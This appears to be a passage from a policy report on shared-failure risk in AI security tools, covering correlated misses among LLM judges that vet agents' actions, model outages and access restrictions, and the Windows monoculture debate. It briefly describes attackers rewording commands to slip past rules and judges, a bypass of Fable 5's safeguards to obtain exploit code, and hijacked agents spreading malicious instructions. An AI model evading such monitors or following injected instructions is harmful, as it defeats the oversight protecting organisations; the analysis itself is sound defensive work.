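Three of the four judges were Claude models, but the fourth, GPT-5.5, missed many of the same dangerous actions. If we count an action referred to a human as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the dangerous actions and Claude Haiku missed 13.6%. Both missed the same 5.5%, about four times the 1.3% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions. Counted in the same way, pairing it with another judge gave 1.26–1.34 effective layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. The reliance on one vendor is therefore a smaller limitation than it first appears, though all the judges were general-purpose chat models that received similar instructions.

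A safeguard can also improve without making the combination safer. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But the new rules caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had let through. When a vendor says a new version catches 20% more attacks, customers still don't know whether their other tools were already catching them.

The rules did badly on actions that their developers had not planned for. On a set that covered cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, the standard rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. They did much better on the largest set, but the developers had already patched the rules to fix some failures found there. Yang also tested the safeguards on another research team's collection of dangerous commands, and every safeguard missed most of them. On that collection, the overlap in misses between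 rules and judges was only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

In the main test, Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but there were too few shared misses to rule out a modest one. The test therefore did not prove that the rules and judges were independent.

It is also unclear why the judges failed together. They may have shared training data or tendencies, or some actions may have been hard for any judge to assess. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra overlap, depending on how the study measured it, and found no reliable way to attribute the rest to shared design. A differently trained judge could help a buyer if the shared failures come from training, but changing vendors would achieve little if the actions are hard for every judge.

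No attacker adapted to the safeguards in Yang's tests, so the pairing of rules and judge might do worse in practice. An attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them, then reword it to get past the judge. Yang describes an earlier study in which an attacker did adapt to seven defences built around one model. Correlations between the defences' misses ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs that the study could measure. None of those defences was a handwritten set of rules like Yang's, so the study can't show whether such rules would still complement a judge against an attacker who adapts.

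Yang also found that customers may not be using the model they think they are. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each response. A company that wants two different models to check each other therefore needs to record which model answered.

### What antivirus products show

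None of these experiments tested commercial AI security products as sold to customers. The closest evidence comes from antivirus software. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey, describes a study that ran 32 commercial antivirus products on 1,599 malware samples over 178 days. Later work on the same data found that using more than two products reduced the time a system was at risk. But *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites experiments in which several products together still missed some infections.

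Products with different names can contain the same detection engine. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware data, covers 11 antivirus products that use Bitdefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. The firewall and antivirus product ZoneAlarm used to run on Kaspersky's engine. Some products also copy other products' detections, which can spread a mistake between companies that have no contract with each other.

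Researchers who combine antivirus results have to allow for correlation between products. The tool *ClarAVy* (2025) identifies a piece of malware's family by comparing the labels that many products give it, and it counts matching labels from related products as a single vote. Common ownership, licensed engines and copying account for much of the correlation, but researchers still don't fully understand the rest.

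Security vendors that build on the same Claude model are in a similar position to antivirus companies that license the same engine. *MalDICT* confirmed many of the links between antivirus products from public information. Much less is public about the models inside AI security products.

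## Losing a model provider that many defenders use

Security products that run on the same model share its mistakes, and they all lose access if it becomes unavailable. This can happen because of a technical fault, government intervention, or a provider's decision to limit who may use the model. A model can also change while the products that run on it still seem to work normally. Most security chiefs in BCG's survey used AI labs' tools directly, and three labs receive nearly all business spending on models, so any of these events could affect many defenders at once.

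### What stops when the model stops

A tool like Charlotte AI sends a request to a model and waits for the answer. If none arrives, the parts of the product that don't need the model can usually keep working. An endpoint agent can still block files that match rules stored on the computer, and detection software can still raise alerts. But the product can no longer summarise an incident, answer an analyst's question or assess whether an alert matters.

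Designers have to decide in advance what a safeguard does when it gets no answer. It can fail open, which means letting everything through, or fail closed, which means blocking everything.

| Tool | What can continue on fixed rules | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Blocking known bad senders | New kinds of phishing reach staff | No email arrives |
| Judge of an AI agent's actions | Blocking forbidden commands | The agent acts without the judge's check | The agent stops working |
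| Alert triage agent | Raising alerts | Alerts close unread | Every alert goes to a person |

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 20,000 actions a day, two of them dangerous, and an LLM judge checks them all. During a 12-hour outage, a judge that fails open lets through one dangerous action on average, while one that fails closed blocks that action and 9,999 legitimate ones. An attacker who notices the outage can send many more dangerous actions while it lasts, so failing open can be riskier than these figures suggest. Failing closed is also risky because staff who can't work may switch the judge off, much as some of Cloudflare's customers sent their traffic around its filters.

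Failures in alert triage are less noticeable. If an agent normally closes 9,500 of a company's 10,000 daily alerts, staff read the other 500. A 12-hour outage leaves them with 5,000 unsorted alerts, which would take ten days to read at their usual rate. They will probably wait for the agent to come back, which gives an intruder up to 12 more hours.

The choices also interact. If an email filter and a judge of agents' actions use the same model and both fail open, an outage of that model removes both checks between a malicious email and a harmful action.

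### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic took two of its models offline for 19 days because of a US government order. It had released them, as two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

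Products that depended on Fable 5 lost it with almost no warning. Vercel, whose gateway routes software requests to different companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all users and said it did not know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* warned that applications with the model's name written into their code could fail until access returned or they switched to another model. Both reports concern AI products in general, and neither describes a security tool that missed an attack.

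The evidence from security teams mostly concerns lost opportunities. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers had similar tools. More than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. In their letter, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, they argued that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

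The weakness was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing the problem was minor, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

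The suspension probably did little damage to defensive products because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against Claude Opus, which several large security vendors already use, could have disabled parts of many products in one evening.

A second provider might not have helped a vendor that needed the newest models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate systems, so one technical fault is unlikely to stop both, but both are under the authority of the same government.

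### Who gets the strongest models

Providers also restrict access by choice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave 11 launch partners access to the model for defensive work, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

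Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. By November, the listed prices for Mythos 5.2 had fallen to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter security firms that handle clients' secrets.

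OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relies more on checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once verified. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive work that refuses fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI had earlier offered its most permissive models by invitation only. Government applicants go through the same vetting as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

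Anthropic widened its access in steps:

| 2026 | Who could use Mythos models |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| August | Business customers scanning their own code with Claude Security, with partners' products to follow |
| October | Security teams that pass vetting for one of three access tiers, and individuals for one of those tiers |

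The June group included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access.

The case for restriction is that the same request can serve a defender or an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks for code that exploits a published flaw in order to test a repair. The standard version of GPT-5.5 flags or declines the request, while a vetted user can get help. Without vetting, an attacker could get the same code and use it on any company that had not yet made the repair. Early access also gives selected defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have similar models.

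The objection to these programmes is that the labs choose which defenders get access, and the rest have weaker tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. Selective access could also concentrate the security market further. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos from the first day, while a competing startup might have had to wait months, however good its engineers were.

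How much a defender loses depends on the work it does. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to review code, find flaws in their own software and triage alerts, but its filters may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether a flaw is exploitable. A startup that sells alert triage therefore loses much less than one that sells attack testing. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had been telling companies with industrial control systems they did not need Mythos.

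Anthropic's August change tries to address both concerns. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says a partner's product would run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer could not ask the model for an attack. More defenders would benefit, but each would depend on both the partner and Anthropic, and many would get Mythos through a vendor they already use.

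### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much work a large customer faces when it has to remove a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified use until early 2026. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

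The designation rests on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate their technology. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

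On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad intent and conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation. The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case. If the majority's reasoning survives, it could threaten other providers, since they also build refusals into their models.

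Hegseth first gave the military until 27 August to stop using Claude, but later memos moved the deadline to 2 September and then 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, less than a page long, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), which cites the BBC. The BBC attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. The removal took about seven months from Hegseth's announcement.

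A source close to Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven targeting and intelligence software, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of the software, a source told Air Force Times (2026). Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon removed Claude faster than that, but this doesn't show that the replacements did every job as well. In March, some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

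Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense points out that a company may not know that an application it bought relies on Anthropic. In *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), the defence contractor General Atomics told its own suppliers to comply with the order. A security vendor with Claude in its product would face the same demand if it sold to defence contractors. The ban covers only work on defence contracts, so the vendor could keep Claude for other customers, but it would then have to maintain two versions.

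Most of this evidence concerns intelligence analysis, coding and office work. CBS News reports that the Pentagon's order also covered key systems for cyber warfare, but we can't infer from that how long it takes to replace the model in a defensive tool. A commercial triage agent would not need military certification, but its vendor would still have to rewrite the agent's instructions for the new model and test them.

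### When the model changes without notice

A provider can alter a product's behaviour without an outage by changing the model, its safety filters or the rules for choosing which model answers a request. For example, an older Claude model answered many of Yang's requests for Opus 5.

Suppose three vendors use the same model to rate how dangerous an action is from 0 to 100, and block anything above 80. The old version rates a certain attack at 85, and a new version rates it at 75. On the day the provider switches versions, all three products start letting the attack through. Releasing updates in stages would not protect the vendors' customers, because the vendors have not released an update.

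The new version may still make customers safer on average, for example if it misses 6% of attacks and the old one missed 10%. But if the old version caught a third of the attacks that the new one misses, every product that uses the model gets the same new weaknesses at once. An attacker who finds a weakness in one product can try it on the others.

Security tools are especially exposed to changes in filters because they routinely handle malicious code and phishing messages, which a filter may wrongly flag as an attack by the user. Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced the change and notifies users when a request is blocked, but people who use Fable 5 through another company's product may never see the notice. If that product uses Opus 4.8 to check Fable 5's answers, Opus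 4.8 could end up checking its own answers to the requests that look most dangerous.

The substitutions in Yang's tests happened in a research experiment, and Anthropic described the filter's effect on ordinary programming, so neither case shows a security product missing an attack because its model changed. Such a failure would be hard to recognise, since the vendor would see only a missed attack and might not think to check which model had answered.

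## Would more variety make defenders safer?

More variety would make it less likely that many organisations fail at once, but it can also make a single organisation easier to attack. Security specialists have argued about this since 2003, when the dispute was about Microsoft Windows. Some assumptions on both sides change when the product is an AI tool that its supplier updates centrally.

### The 2003 case against Windows

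*CyberInsecurity*, the report by Geer and colleagues, starts from the fact that nearly everyone used the same operating system. By IDC's estimate, Windows made up 94% of the client software that American consumers bought in 2002. An attacker who found a flaw in one computer could expect to find it in almost all the others.

Attacks could also spread without further work by the attacker. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and each infected computer then attacks others. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the next machine was very likely to have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues call this cascade failure. Spare computers don't help if they share the flaw, so the defence has to be using different kinds of computer.

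The report's next premise is that Microsoft held on to customers by tying its programs together through complicated, undocumented connections, which made each program hard to replace. Geer and colleagues argue that this complexity also made Windows less secure. They say Microsoft's operating systems contain four to six times as much code as competitors' systems, assume that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and conclude that we should expect 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That estimate comes from a rule of thumb rather than a count of actual flaws.

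Customers could not keep up with the patches either. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, and the Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

Geer and colleagues wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival operating systems, and to let people sue when security flaws harmed them. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They saw little point in splitting Microsoft into two companies, because that would create two monopolies.

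The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had already campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer soon lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a consultancy that did business with Microsoft. He blamed the report, while both companies denied that Microsoft had played a part, according to eWeek.

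### What the critics said

Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. He argued that a company with several operating systems pays more to buy and maintain them, and has to write its own applications several times. He drew a comparison with airlines, which don't buy many types of aircraft just to keep one design defect from grounding the whole fleet.

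After the Slammer worm disrupted Continental Airlines, its security director, Andre Gold, considered using more than one system but found that each would need its own specialists. A security executive at a financial institution worried that spending too much on variety would leave no money to secure the result. Both spoke to eWeek for *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Other critics doubted that sameness had caused the worms. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) pointed out that more websites ran on Apache than on Microsoft's web server, yet the devastating worms had hit Microsoft's. It blamed shoddy software instead. The comparison shows that popularity alone doesn't make a product fail, but a serious flaw in a popular product still harms more people.

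The security specialist Marcus Ranum argued that there was no monoculture because Windows computers differed in their settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, answered that computers form a monoculture when enough of them share a vulnerability, even if they differ in other ways, and that people may not notice they have passed this threshold until afterwards.

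Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he conceded much of the critics' case. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different defences around them. He also thought that one system locked down by experts was far safer than two set up by less expert staff, and that two systems added little variety anyway.

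That last point is too pessimistic about accidents. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, where harm grows with the square of the number of firms down at once, expected harm falls from 10,000 with one vendor to 5,050 with two equal vendors, a reduction of almost half.

Aucsmith, Ranum and Schneier all argued that variety in antivirus software and firewalls limits the damage from identical operating systems. If organisations now buy the same AI defensive tools, they lose that variety. The critics' best argument about Windows is therefore a reason to worry about monocultures in security products. Geer had already mentioned the Witty worm, which attacked security software and appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was announced.

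### A second product can be a second way in

Schneier's remaining objection is that a single company using two operating systems is open to attacks on either. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a way into any given system, and the company runs half its computers on each of two systems. Attackers then have a 19% chance of getting into at least one system, compared with 10% if the company used only one. They have a 1% chance of getting into both directly.

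If a company runs a second system on half of its computers and intruders can't move between the halves, it loses the same share of computers on average as it would with one system, but it rarely loses all of them. If intruders can move easily between the halves, the second system nearly doubles the chance of losing every computer.

In 2007 a workshop considered this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly all its desktop computers to run the same software. The workshop report by Schneider (Fred Schneider of Cornell University, not Bruce Schneier) divides attacks into three classes:

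| Attack | What it exploits | With identical systems | With varied systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a system | Experts can prepare one setup carefully | Some machine probably has a mistake |
| Technology | Flaws in the software | One attack can work everywhere | One attack works on some machines |
| Trust | Machines that trust their neighbours | The attacker needs a flaw in the shared system | The attacker can start with whichever machine is weakest |

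The workshop recommended that the Air Force go ahead with identical computers because participants believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to check this.

Adding a second AI defensive tool helps when an attacker has to get past both tools, but it adds risk when breaking into either one is enough. If two filters check the same email, a malicious message gets through only if both miss it. Two endpoint agents with full control of a computer, however, give attackers two suppliers to break into. Many AI defensive tools both check for attacks and hold powerful permissions, so adding one can catch more attacks but also gives attackers another way in.

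Suppose a company faces one serious attack a year. Its current tool misses 10% of such attacks, and adding a second tool would cut this to 4.6%. Each supplier also has a 0.5% yearly chance of a compromise that lets attackers into the company. With the second tool, the company's yearly chance of a breach falls from 10.5% to 5.6%. If the second tool cut the miss rate only to 9.8%, the chance of a breach would rise to 10.7%. A company that adds a second tool therefore has good reason to choose one that can read its data but not change its systems.

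### Varying identical software automatically

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends a way to get some of the benefits of both uniformity and variety. Everyone uses the same software, but a program automatically varies its details on each machine.

The best-known way to add variety is address space layout randomisation. Many attacks corrupt a program's memory so that it jumps to instructions the attacker chooses, which requires knowing where those instructions are. Randomisation puts parts of the program in different places in memory on different machines. The program still works normally for its user, but an attack that assumes the wrong layout usually makes it crash. Microsoft added this to Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek he felt "total vindication".

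If there are 256 possible layouts and a worm tries the same attack on a million computers, it will gain control of about 3,900 of them. The program under attack will probably crash on the other 996,000. This helps a great deal against spying, but helps less at a hospital that needs its computers to keep running. Schneider also warns that the information a program leaves behind after a crash may reveal its layout to the attacker.

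Randomisation can have little effect on performance. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, added it to a small operating system that runs a single application and found that starting time, speed and memory use stayed about the same. Other kinds of variation slow programs more. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes a tool that builds a different version of a program for each user. When the tool is also used to try to hide how long calculations take, the program can run up to eight times slower.

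More ambitious schemes keep changing a system while it runs. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), they are rare because the changes often have to happen within seconds, few people have the expertise, and a scheme for one network seldom suits another. AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, but *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) finds that this does not eliminate correlated failures.

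Randomising an AI defensive tool's memory layout mainly helps against attackers who exploit a flaw in the tool's own code. It would not have stopped the back door in SolarWinds's updates, because the back door was part of the program and would have run under any layout. CrowdStrike's faulty file would probably have crashed computers anyway, since the agent tried to read an item that did not exist.

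Memory layout does not affect how a model evaluates an attack. A supplier could give each customer's model slightly different instructions, but Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to make coding errors more independent.

### The old premises and centrally updated tools

Central updates make customers' software more alike than it was in 2003. Companies used to install patches at different times, or not at all, so they ran many versions of the same product. A supplier of AI tools can now put nearly every customer on the same version within hours, and a model in the provider's cloud may have only one version in use. This removes some of the differences that Ranum and Bruce Schneier were counting on. Central updates also mean that customers no longer stay exposed for six months to a flaw the supplier has already fixed.

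The premise about automatic spread mostly fails, because CrowdStrike's faulty file and SolarWinds's back door went from the supplier to its customers, not from one customer to another. CrowdStrike could stop the spread by withdrawing its file, which isn't possible with a worm. But a supplier can reach all its customers at once, so none of them has time to learn from what happened to the others. Worms could also return in a new form if a hijacked AI agent can email malicious instructions to other companies' agents that run on the same model.

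Complexity still helps vendors keep customers, though security platforms are often less tightly integrated than Windows was. In ITWeb's *Countering cyber tool sprawl with security platforms* (2026), Forrester analyst Allie Mellen describes platforms made up of products from several acquisitions that have matching colours but separate login screens. A customer's contract and data may lock it into such a platform even though it gets little integration.

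The 50% limit would not restrict any vendor in endpoint protection as a whole, where Microsoft's share is about 29%, but a vendor could exceed it in a particular industry. A similar limit on AI models might affect Anthropic, which receives 55% of US business spending on them. The comparison is rough because Geer and colleagues wanted to limit the share of computers, not of spending.

### The security case for one supplier

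A supplier that monitors email, logins and computers together can connect clues that separate tools would each report alone. Suppose that on a normal day, 1% of a company's 5,000 employees receive a suspicious email, 1% log in from an unfamiliar place and 1% start an unusual program. Three separate tools would each raise 50 false alerts a day. If the events are independent, all three will happen to the same person on the same day only about once in 200 days, so a tool that covers all three can treat the combination as urgent. Real events are less independent, since people who travel may do several unusual things at once, but the combination is still much more informative than any one event.

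Mellen considers a single data model essential to a good platform and expects AI agents to need one too. Such a model records events from every tool in a common form. The benefit comes from sharing data, which doesn't strictly require a single supplier. A company can send records from several suppliers' tools to one database, but somebody has to translate them and keep the translations working as the products change.

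Using one supplier can also leave fewer gaps between products. *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026) discusses a study by Burley and Siers of 15 senior professionals in security, technology and related fields. The paper describes a "Frankenstein effect", in which poorly coordinated products leave inconsistent rules and large gaps in configuration. With fewer systems, staff can learn each one more thoroughly. During an attack, an integrated tool might delete a malicious email, disable the victim's account and isolate the computer in one operation, while separate tools would need staff or custom software to pass information between them.

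Participants in the same study warned that a simpler list of vendors can hide complicated dependencies further down the supply chain. One said, "I have no way of knowing my impact radius." Mellen adds that a company with fewer vendors may end up with more tools, since one platform can contain many.

A large supplier also has more attacks to learn from. If a new attack hits one customer in 10,000 each day, a supplier with 100,000 customers will see about ten cases on the first day, while one with 1,000 will wait about ten days for its first. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) accept this advantage in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, although Geer had been the leading critic of monoculture. They cite a study in which antivirus software stopped 62% of malware on first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month. The study shows that antivirus software and its updates help,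 but not how much a supplier's size contributed.

Their paper also explains how a large provider can lose its advantage by attracting more attacks. Suppose a small company that defends itself repels 75% of attacks and faces one attack in a given period. A large provider repels 99.9%. The company is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks in that period, because the chance of repelling all 287 is 0.999²⁸⁷, or about 0.75.

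This calculation overstates the risk of using a large provider, because it assumes that any successful attack on the provider also harms the company. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, entered only a small share of the networks they could have reached. Still, customers aren't necessarily safer just because the provider is much more likely to stop any given attack.

### What independent studies have measured

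There is little independent evidence on how much integration improves security. Most published figures seem to come from companies that sell platforms, and there seems to be no independent study comparing breach rates at organisations that use one AI security platform with those at similar organisations that use several suppliers. The interviews by Burley and Siers are independent of vendors, but they record the opinions of experienced people, not breach rates.

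The closest evidence comes from hospitals and predates today's AI tools. According to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018), hospitals that used more security systems did not have fewer breaches. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who studied hospitals' security investments and data breaches, argue that the effect of these investments depends on whether a hospital adopts technology in substance or only symbolically. Adding products may therefore achieve little, but these findings don't show whether the products should come from one supplier.

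*Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im, 2020) examined 446 hospital groups between 2009 and 2017. Groups with more complex IT had more breaches, and the results supported the idea that using standard security products across a group's hospitals reduces breaches. In later work by the same researchers, summarised in Texas McCombs' *Complexity*, incompatible systems and improvised exchanges of patient data were associated with more breaches, and a common data warehouse with fewer. A warehouse adds another system that can fail, but Tanriverdi told Gallaga, in *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, that it can reduce risk by giving structure to exchanges that staff had previously improvised.

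These results support common standards and shared data within an organisation. They are weaker evidence for buying everything from one supplier, because a hospital group can standardise on products from several suppliers. Well-run groups may also be more likely both to standardise and to avoid breaches. And a study that counts each group's breaches can't show how much harm would follow if a product used by hundreds of groups failed everywhere on the same day.

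Some evidence also suggests that larger organisations respond more slowly. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite data on 300 businesses in which large ones took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to patch half of the flaws that nobody had yet exploited. But those businesses were patching their own systems, which is different from a supplier sending updates to its customers.

### Why arguments about hiring carry over only in part

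Hedden and Raghavan's defense of algorithmic monoculture is mainly about hiring. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or two. A shared algorithm may change who is left without work, but not how many people are. They extend this argument to loans, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend.

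Security has no such limit, so an attack that gets past one company's filter can get past a thousand others on the same day. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their reply fails in cases like this, such as film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They expect competition to encourage variety there, since few people would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. Competition may do less to make security buyers choose differently, because a security chief is less likely to be blamed for a choice that other companies also made.

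A job applicant can raise their score on a hiring algorithm by learning useful skills or by gaming it, which means learning what the algorithm rewards. A single shared algorithm may make gaming more attractive. Hedden and Raghavan find that variety can also encourage gaming, since an applicant facing many algorithms can pick one employer and game that employer's algorithm. Attackers have no honest way to improve, so every change they make to get past a filter is gaming.

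Whether variety stops an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of getting past any given product. If a thousand firms share one product, the attacker has a 10% chance of reaching all of them. If ten products protect 100 firms each and fail independently, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting past at least one, but a success will usually reach only 100 or 200 firms. Variety therefore helps a thief who needs only one victim, but makes it harder for a government to disable a whole country.

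Hedden and Raghavan's best defence of monoculture is that one shared algorithm can combine many others. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers chose the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did almost as well with separate algorithms, and worst with an ordinary shared algorithm. A security supplier could likewise combine the judgements of several different models, which would give even a small customer some protection against one model's blind spots. But every customer would still depend on the same update system, and an attacker could practise against the same combination. The simulations also assumed that the employers' estimates had independent errors, whereas AI models from different companies share many of their errors.

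Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it can stop people from learning. If a good option does badly in its first few trials, everyone who shares that information may give up on it and never discover the mistake. Separate groups are less likely to all give up. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options.

This applies well to alert triage. If a shared agent wrongly learns that a certain kind of alert is harmless, it will close those alerts at every customer, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct it. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of making this mistake. The chance that ten independent agents would all make it is about one in ten million, and an agent that kept investigating those alerts could warn the others. Real agents are less independent, so the advantage would be smaller.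 Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google and Netflix avoid getting stuck by sometimes showing people results that look worse. A dominant security supplier could similarly have analysts investigate a random sample of the alerts its agent would have closed, if it were willing to pay for their time.

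## Ways to limit shared failure and what they cost

Vendors can limit the damage from a faulty update quite cheaply by sending it to a few machines first. Protecting against a compromised supplier or a weakness in a shared AI model costs more, and buyers usually have to pay for it themselves. Much of the benefit goes to other organisations, which gives regulators a reason to step in.

### Releasing updates in stages

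After its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike promised to release its content files in stages and to give customers more control over when the files arrive. Vendors in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for companies that make Windows security products, now commit to release updates gradually and to test their incident response plans, according to SecurityWeek.

Staging an update delays protection for most customers. In an example with invented figures, a vendor with 10,000 customers sends out 300 updates a year. Each update blocks a new attack that would otherwise break into one customer a day, but one update in 1,500, or one every five years, crashes every computer that receives it.

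| How the vendor releases updates | Extra break-ins a year | Customers crashed a year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 0 | 2,000 |
| To 1% of customers, then the rest an hour later | 12 | 20 |
| To 1% of customers, then the rest a week later | 2,079 | 20 |

Waiting an hour is worthwhile here unless a break-in costs a customer more than about 160 times as much as a crash. If faults show up within the first hour, waiting a week only gives attackers more time. A longer wait might be justified for changes whose faults take days to appear.

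In an emergency, the vendor might do better to skip the first stage. If an attack is breaking into 1,000 customers a day, waiting an hour allows about 41 more break-ins, while sending the update to everyone at once crashes the systems of about seven more customers on average. But a rushed update is more likely to be faulty. If haste raised the chance of a fault to one in 200, the expected number of customers with crashed systems would rise to about 50, and waiting would be better, assuming a crash does as much harm as a break-in.

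Customers who control when updates arrive can protect their most important machines from a faulty one. A hospital might let its office computers receive updates early and its intensive care computers receive them late. This works only if some machines are updated early. If every customer chooses the latest slot, the vendor won't learn of a fault until the update has reached them all. Customers who delay updates are also exposed to new threats for longer, and an attacker who obtains an update early can work out what those customers' tools can't yet detect.

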